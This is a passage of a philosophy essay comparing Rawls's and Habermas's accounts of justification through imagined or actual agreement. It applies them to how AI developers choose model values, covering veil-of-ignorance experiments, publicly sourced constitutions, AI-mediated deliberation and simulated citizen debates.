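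Gaon builds on the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib, who distinguishes the "generalized other", a bearer of the same rights as everyone else, from the "concrete other", a person with a particular life. Like Rosenfeld, Benhabib thought that Rawls's parties cannot really change places behind the veil of ignorance. Forst defended Rawls by saying that the original position establishes only equality and reciprocity, and that concrete people are considered when citizens deal with further questions. Gaon replies that Habermas cannot use this defence because he wants to derive the principles themselves from actual argument, and so needs concrete people to justify them.

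Habermas answered Benhabib by separating the justification of a norm from its application. Participants first ask whether everyone could accept a norm, such as the norm that surgeons need consent. Someone facing a particular case then asks whether that norm is the appropriate one given every relevant detail, such as that the patient is unconscious and bleeding. Gaon objects that the person who applies the norm must also be impartial, so the separation only moves the problem from justification to application.

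A more direct reply is that impartiality does not require anyone to become abstract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in a moral discourse imaginatively change places with particular others, and that "there would be nothing to gain" from doing so if those others were not particular. A midwife who favours home births can learn why an anaesthetist fears them, and admit that he has a point, without ceasing to be a midwife. Gaon seems to overlook the possibility that a discussion may become more impartial because many partial people correct one another.

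Her argument is stronger against Habermas's sharp distinction between moral norms, which hold for everyone, and ethical values, which belong to a particular way of life. In 2012 a court in Cologne ruled that circumcising a boy for religious reasons was bodily harm, and later that year the German parliament passed a law permitting it. Critics of the practice saw a moral question about a child's body, while many Jewish and Muslim parents saw their religious way of life at stake. People have to decide which kind of question they are facing before they know whether to demand universal agreement, yet (U) is supposed to separate the two kinds.

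Gaon also suspects that Habermas, by relying on Kohlberg's stages of moral development, decides in advance what a mature participant is like. The psychologist Carol Gilligan challenged those stages by describing a moral outlook centred on care and responsibility, which she associated especially with women. Gaon does not consider this research conclusive, but she thinks it casts serious doubt on whether Kohlberg described human development in general. If he did not, a participant who reasons from care might seem immature only because the stages describe how other people develop.

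### People who cannot speak

The person most affected by the German dispute was an infant, who could take no part in it. Habermas allows for such cases through advocatory discourse, in which participants speak for those who are absent and think through what they might say. He had used a similar idea in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), where a theorist simulates a discussion between groups with opposed interests to find out which common interests a society suppresses. The theorist asks what people would agree to if they knew enough about their society. Habermas treated the answer as a hypothesis, but the method is still close to what he later criticized Rawls for doing.

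The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents advocacy, or speaking for people who are absent, as a reason to doubt that the contrast between monological and dialogical ethics makes any difference. Nobody can hold a discussion with everyone a norm affects, who may include every living person and the unborn. Habermas must therefore accept a discussion among a few people, perhaps only two, who have to imagine what all the others would say. Such a discussion differs very little from one person's reflection, and Habermas has trouble explaining why it should produce better knowledge.

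Two advocates can still reason more carefully than one, because each may notice a mistake the other has missed. They can therefore provide the criticism that the third step of Habermas's 1983 argument requires. But the second step requires absent people, such as the infant, to judge their own interests, and neither advocate can do that for them.

How much this matters depends on why people are absent. Men who were circumcised as infants can later say whether they are glad of it. Their answers will differ and come too late to change what was done to them, but they can inform decisions about other children. Future generations will also be able to answer, but not to the people who made the decision. Some people with very severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to answer. Many norms affect them, including norms about medical care and the use of force, so actual agreement among everyone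 affected by those norms is impossible even in principle. For such norms, Habermas has to rely on the words "could meet", whichever reading of (D) he adopts.

Advocates can still change a discussion. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked residents to help plan for 2060, and had some groups speak as if they already lived in that year. These groups tended to propose more ambitious plans, while the others concentrated on present needs. However, they could not check their guesses with the people of 2060, and only present residents had votes.

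Rawls has an advantage on this last point. Once he adopted English's proposal about saving, the parties had to take later generations as seriously as their own, whereas those present in an advocatory discourse choose who will speak for the unborn and can ignore what the advocate says. The original position is a kind of advocatory discourse in which representatives speak for everyone. Habermas can still object that Rawls uses advocates for people who can speak for themselves. That is a fair objection about whom philosophers and governments should consult, but it no longer relies on the claim that imagined agreement justifies nothing.

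### Whether anything divides Rawls and Habermas

Christopher McMahon went further in his 2002 article "Why There Is No Issue between Habermas and Rawls". His argument about (U) from two years earlier gives one reason to take the title's claim seriously. If strong dialogicality is incoherent, as he believes, Habermas is left with the weak kind, which Rawls's general reflective equilibrium already provides. Participants in Habermas's discourse could also use the original position as one argument among others, since the rules of discourse allow a speaker to ask what people would choose if they did not know their place in society.

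The view that people must keep real discussions open brings Habermas and Rawls closest together, because Rawls also expects citizens to keep criticizing his device. But the two still disagree about whether citizens must exchange reasons before treating a norm as justified. In the religious school case, the answer determines whether the three citizens need to have their conversation at all.

In *The Habermas-Rawls dispute redivivus*, Finlayson (2007) agrees that commentators have misunderstood the dispute but draws the opposite conclusion. He rejects the widespread opinion that nothing is at issue, arguing that readers went wrong by comparing (U) with the original position, when the real disagreement is about how to justify political norms and what makes them legitimate. In *Where the Right Gets in*, Finlayson (2016) repeats that neither (U) nor the original position is relevant to the actual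 dispute, which is about democratic legitimacy. His 2019 book on the debate accordingly gives space to *Between Facts and Norms*, as Hinsch notes in his review, *The Habermas-Rawls Debate*.

Finlayson is right that (U) and the original position have different purposes. (U) tests a norm that somebody has already proposed, while the parties in the original position choose from a list of principles. Habermas and Rawls also mean different things by "justice". It would therefore be a mistake to test the same norm with both procedures to see which gives the better answer. But Habermas compared the two himself when he called Rawls's procedure monological in 1983, and he began his 1995 criticisms with the design of the original position. Finlayson's correction applies better to the later stages of the debate than to its origin.

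Both theories still rely on imagined agreement when the dispute moves to legitimacy. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas holds that a law is legitimate only if all citizens can assent to it in a legally organized process of discussion and lawmaking. Rawls's principle of legitimacy likewise depends on what all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. Suppose a parliament passes a tax on second homes by 310 votes to 290. The minority has not assented to the tax, and many citizens have never read the constitution, so both philosophers have to ask what these people could accept.

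Habermas makes actual discussion part of his test. On his view, a king who worked out alone that everyone could accept a tax would have no legitimate authority to impose it, even if he were right. Rawls would also reject the king's tax, because his first principle of justice gives all citizens equal political rights.

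## Whether an AI developer can reason on the public's behalf

A company that builds an AI chatbot is in a position rather like the king's. Its staff decide how the chatbot answers a teenager who asks about suicide, or whether it helps write a political advertisement. Hundreds of millions of people live with those decisions, and few had any part in making them. Researchers use the term "alignment" for making an AI system act on suitable values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) suggests that Rawls's veil of ignorance could help to choose those values.

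Gabriel, a philosopher then working at the AI company DeepMind, begins with Rawls's point that reasonable people persistently disagree about morality. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. He considers principles that people already share, such as human rights, methods of adding up people's preferences, and what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. He thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of this principle, an AI system would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

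Gabriel works this out in about a paragraph without consulting anyone, as Rawls said a person could. He does not claim that a company may act on such reasoning without asking the public, and he wants any shared principles for AI to come from an inclusive, cross-cultural process. But his proposal raises the question of whether a developer that reasons carefully behind the veil may set a model's values without involving the people affected.

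Rawls designed the veil of ignorance for the basic structure of society, and it is unclear whether a private company is part of that structure. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute between philosophers who include only institutions with legal power to coerce and others who judge by how deeply an institution affects people's lives. On the first view, an AI company resembles a newspaper, which may choose its own editorial line within the law. Whether a developer can reason on the public's behalf is a more pressing question on the second view, because a model that screens job applicants or advises patients can affect people who never chose to use it.

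### A rule for every patient

Suppose a developer has to decide how a medical chatbot should talk about surgery. Behind the veil he could be any patient. He would hate to learn too late that an operation might blind him, so he chooses a rule requiring the chatbot to state serious risks plainly.

In 1995 Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes published interviews with Navajo people in Arizona, many of whom believed that speaking of a bad outcome could help bring it about. A patient who shares this belief may feel that the chatbot is endangering her by describing risks. Asking first whether she wants to hear them would not be enough, because the question implies that there are some. The developer can protect her from behind the veil, but only if he knows that people like her exist. His mistake is a gap in general knowledge, like that of the philosopher who overlooked sexual harassment in 1970.

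A developer could try to anticipate the public's objections by imagining them or having a model produce them. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, call this a "soft" version of Habermas's programme, and cite a recent proposal to build AI systems that anticipate the counterarguments of the people they affect. They point out that Habermas wanted the "hard" version, an actual discussion with those people, but that a developer could do both. The soft version depends on the developer or the model producing the right objections, and the perspective-taking experiments give little reason to rely on imagination alone.

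### Choosing alone in an experiment

A developer might at least check whether other people behind a veil would choose as he did. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, which reports five online studies built around a tree-harvesting game. Participants were in groups of four, had fields with different numbers of trees, and earned more money for larger harvests. An AI assistant could either help the players with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest. Participants chose which principle it should follow, some knowing which field they had and others behind a veil.

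In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. In the second study, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6, which would raise an even split to about 72 per cent. The researchers then assigned new fields and asked participants to choose again. Among those who had helped the worst-off and would now lose money by doing so, 66 per cent of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices predicted those choices much better than their attitudes to risk did. This suggests that they were not simply gambling, contrary to what Harsanyi's account of the veil would imply.

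These results support Rawls's expectations about how people choose behind a veil, but they give little support to a developer who wants to decide for others. Weidinger and colleagues told each participant that he had been picked at random to decide for his group, which is close to Rawls's description in §24. The other group members were bots, with no needs for the participant to misunderstand.

The researchers also wrote the only two principles on offer. In the fifth study, they replaced the verbal descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. The veil then made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that people need principles put into words before they can reason well about them. Another possible explanation is that a phrase such as "most disadvantaged" already suggests who deserves help. Either way, whoever writes the descriptions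 has some influence over the choice. Weidinger and colleagues say that experiments cannot settle which method of choosing values is fair, and recommend offering people more principles in future.

### Votes on a constitution

Letting people propose the principles gives them more influence. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, trains its models with Constitutional AI. A model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, its constitution, and the developer uses these comparisons to adjust the model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked the American public for such a list.

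They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software then divided them into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated probability that a member of the first group would agree with it by the same probability for the second:

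consensus score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If 90 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one supported a statement, about 69 per cent of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.27 and fail. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because either group could keep a statement out. But the formula protects a minority only if it is large enough, and votes differently enough, for the software to treat it as a group. About one American in a thousand is Navajo, so a sample of this size might include one Navajo person. She could propose that a chatbot should not mention bad outcomes unless asked. If the others found the rule strange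 and voted against it, she could not answer them, because participants exchanged statements and votes but no replies.

Huang and colleagues also made many decisions themselves, which they list openly. They supplied 21 statements to start the process, seven of them from Anthropic's existing constitution. After removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they thought irrelevant, they had 275 left. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. This was technically sensible, but it meant that nobody voted on whether a chatbot should inform on its users. They stopped adding statements once the public's constitution contained 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They did not ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict.

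The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic, which decided whether to use the participants' ideas, later added one principle from this research, on disability, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

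No one could have completed this process alone, because it required other people's votes. But it still comes close to the private voting that Habermas rejected, since nobody had to convince anyone else.

### A discussion through a mediator

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, lets participants respond to one another's views, at least indirectly. People in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on a social or political question. A language model used them to draft a statement that the whole group might endorse, participants criticized the draft, and the model revised it. Tessler and colleagues trained the model to maximize the group's approval. Their experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them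 clearer and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues report that the revised statements gave prominence to dissenting views and did not simply follow the majority.

The participants were not choosing values for an AI system, though a developer could ask them to. A Navajo participant could then object to a draft rule about surgical risks and see whether the next draft took her objection into account, which is much more than a vote would allow. But she would be writing to a model, and the other participants would read her objection only in the model's words. The model's role is like that of the referee Rawls found unnecessary because his parties all reason alike, but real participants may need to question one another directly.

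Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that participants' approval cannot show whether they came to understand one another or the model merely produced wording that nobody minded. A group might endorse "Chatbots should discuss surgery with respect" without noticing that its members disagree about what respect requires. Flechtner claims only that the results fit both explanations, not that they are wrong. Human mediators also have an incentive to settle for vague wording, but they are not usually trained on approval scores alone.

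BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. On that view, people would do better to use the Habermas Machine to prepare for a meeting than to replace one.

### Discussions among simulated people

A developer could save more time by replacing human participants with a model. The developer can instruct the model to answer as a 62-year-old farmer or a young nurse, create several such personas and have them debate. This is a form of advocatory discourse in which all the arguments made on people's behalf come from a model.

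*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such personas represent the public by putting eight policy questions from Korean national surveys to 640 of them. With the main model, the personas' answers differed from those of real Koreans in the same demographic groups by an average of 29 percentage points. Where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

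The researchers then had personas debate in groups of six for three rounds, and between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides. In a control condition called a "sealed monologue", each agent saw only its own earlier contributions, yet in five of the six models the groups ended, on average, in nearly the same place as when they debated. The debate transcripts contain replies and concessions, but most of the shift in positions did not depend on them. The debates resemble the conversation between two people with identical beliefs, although the agents did influence one another somewhat on the one question that divided the personas.

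Jang and colleagues also compared simulations with a real discussion, a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at first, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session. The researchers built agents from 498 real survey records and had them read summaries and debate. In all six models, most agents ended up wanting to halt construction. The simulation lacked the real session's experts and moderators, but in five of the six models the agents' opinions already differed from the panel's before the debate.

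Flechtner found a similar contrast between how a discussion looks and what it achieves. In 1,980 runs, groups of five AI agents discussed topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. Their debates scored 2.94 out of 4 for qualities such as justification and respect, compared with 2.98 for human debates. But the agents' initial opinions were only about a third as diverse as those of the assembly members.

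Flechtner measured the groups' gains with the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how closely two people agree about the relevant considerations with how closely they agree about policy. Suppose two residents of Uppsala largely agree about the considerations for and against a ban on begging, with a correlation of 0.8, but rank the possible policies very differently, with a correlation of 0.2. Their index is 1 − 2 × |0.8 − 0.2| = −0.2. If discussion raises the correlation between their policy rankings to 0.7, the index rises to 0.8. Human assemblies gained 0.099 on average. Agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.029, and their scores fell on contested topics such as begging in Uppsala. In a pilot of 60 runs, personas based on real participants' answers made the groups more diverse than human ones but did not improve the index.

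Other research is more favourable to simulation. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites simulations that recreated election outcomes and a model trained on behavioural data that predicted people's choices in experiments. But it also cites evidence that models understate the variation among people and exaggerate majority views. A simulated Navajo patient might therefore repeat what most Americans say, or express a traditional belief that many Navajo patients do not hold.

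Better models may correct these errors, but *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) reports that replacing human participants with models would still conflict with the values of representation and inclusion. A developer could learn from a perfect simulation what the patient would accept, but the patient would still not have accepted it. Jang and colleagues suggest using models more modestly, to simulate debates that bring out arguments for people to examine.

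### The five practices compared

The table applies the five questions about the word "monological" to these practices. The classification is an interpretation, since most of the researchers had other purposes.

| Practice | Who actually reasons | Could one person complete it? | Perspectives that enter | What actual agreement does | Who declares the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer behind a veil | The developer | Yes | Everyone's, as the developer imagines them | Nothing | The developer |
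| Experiment behind a veil | Many people, separately | Yes, each choice | Each participant's, without knowledge of their position | Gives evidence of what people would choose | The researchers |
| Public input by vote | Many people, mostly separately | No, but they need not exchange reasons | Those of the people sampled | Selects principles | The researchers, then the developer |
| Discussion through a model | Several people, with a model between them | No | Participants' own, as the model restates them | Endorses a statement | The group, but its statement binds nobody |
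| Discussion among personas | No people | Yes, whoever runs the simulation | Those the model generates | Nothing, because no person agrees | Whoever runs the simulation |

In all five cases, a developer can still decide whether to act on the result. Better consultation brings in more perspectives without giving the people consulted any authority.

### Who writes the documents

Anthropic and OpenAI followed the same pattern with their own documents. Both companies chose whom to consult and kept the power to decide what to change. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The philosopher Amanda Askell was its main author, and the company said it had sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. OpenAI's staff write and revise the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked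 more than 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed some passages.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2026) argues that decisions about such documents are often opaque and lack enough public input. It proposes drawing on law, because legislatures and courts in democracies make law through public and accountable procedures. For example, an AI system that sells products would obey the rules against fraud that bind a human seller, whether or not those rules legally apply to it.

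Aligning a model with the law would give citizens' actual decisions a place in its values, which both Rawls and Habermas could welcome. But a developer would have to decide which country's law to follow, and a dictatorship's laws have no democratic authority. The law also leaves many decisions about chatbots open. A law on informed consent may specify what a surgeon must disclose, but not how a chatbot should speak to a patient who fears the disclosure. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe legal alignment as a lower bound that other methods should supplement.

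### What Rawls's reply requires of a developer

Rawls's reply to Habermas depended on his having no power to put his principles into effect. He could say that he used the veil of ignorance only to model convictions about fairness that the public shares, and that everyone was free to criticize the result. Citizens who disliked *A Theory of Justice* could ignore it. An AI developer could make the same reply, but its conclusions take effect whether or not anyone finds them convincing, as a retired judge's would if the government appointed her to set the tax rate.

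The reply therefore helps a developer only if those affected can examine the developer's reasoning and get it changed. Rawls did not write this condition for companies, but it follows from the two levels of his theory, since he uses the outer level to answer the charge of expertise. The patient would need to find out that the chatbot follows a rule about surgical risks and why the developer adopted it. She would also need somewhere to object, and the developer would have to answer her. If the developer could always refuse without giving a reason that others could assess, she would be like the tenants whose association thanks them for their comments and does nothing.

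Changing the document is also pointless unless the model follows it. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether their models followed their constitutions. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle. A critic cannot rely on a model's own account of its reasons either. Henselmans and colleagues questioned nine models about 200 moral dilemmas and found that the models defended their answers fairly well. But for each model the researchers could compare, the justification used a different kind of argument from the reasoning that preceded the answer in at least 20 per cent of the dilemmas.

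### The developer's case

The developer has a serious case for deciding before the public agrees. Nobody can assemble everyone a widely used chatbot affects, including people who will never use it. The chatbot will also answer questions about surgery in some way as soon as it is available, so waiting for agreement does not keep it neutral. Gabriel makes the related point that training a model on people's existing behaviour still requires someone to decide whose behaviour to use.

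The developer can also argue that a majority may want something unjust. If most users in a country wanted a chatbot to insult a religious minority, the developer should refuse, as Bentham should have reprieved the condemned man without waiting for public opinion. Gabriel also thinks that AI may need limits on oppressive uses, even those that a society widely supports. A developer that publishes its reasons lets people contest them later, and it can revise a document much faster than a parliament can amend a law.

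The first two considerations justify provisional decisions. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without consent, but that does not entitle him to keep deciding for her once she wakes. Similarly, the difficulty of consulting everyone does not excuse a developer from consulting the Navajo patients it could easily reach, especially after one of them has complained. The danger of unjust majorities is a good reason to put some rights beyond a vote, but not to let a company choose those rights, since a company can also be unjust and has a commercial interest in the answer.

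The argument about later revision is the strongest of the four, but it works only for mistakes that people can notice and correct. A patient upset by a warning can report it, but a job applicant may never learn that a model ranked her low, and someone who dies after following bad advice cannot object. Where people may be unable to object, a developer has more reason to seek out those affected beforehand and to let someone outside the company check what it has done. It may still have to act before everyone agrees, but until then it cannot claim that the public has justified its choice.
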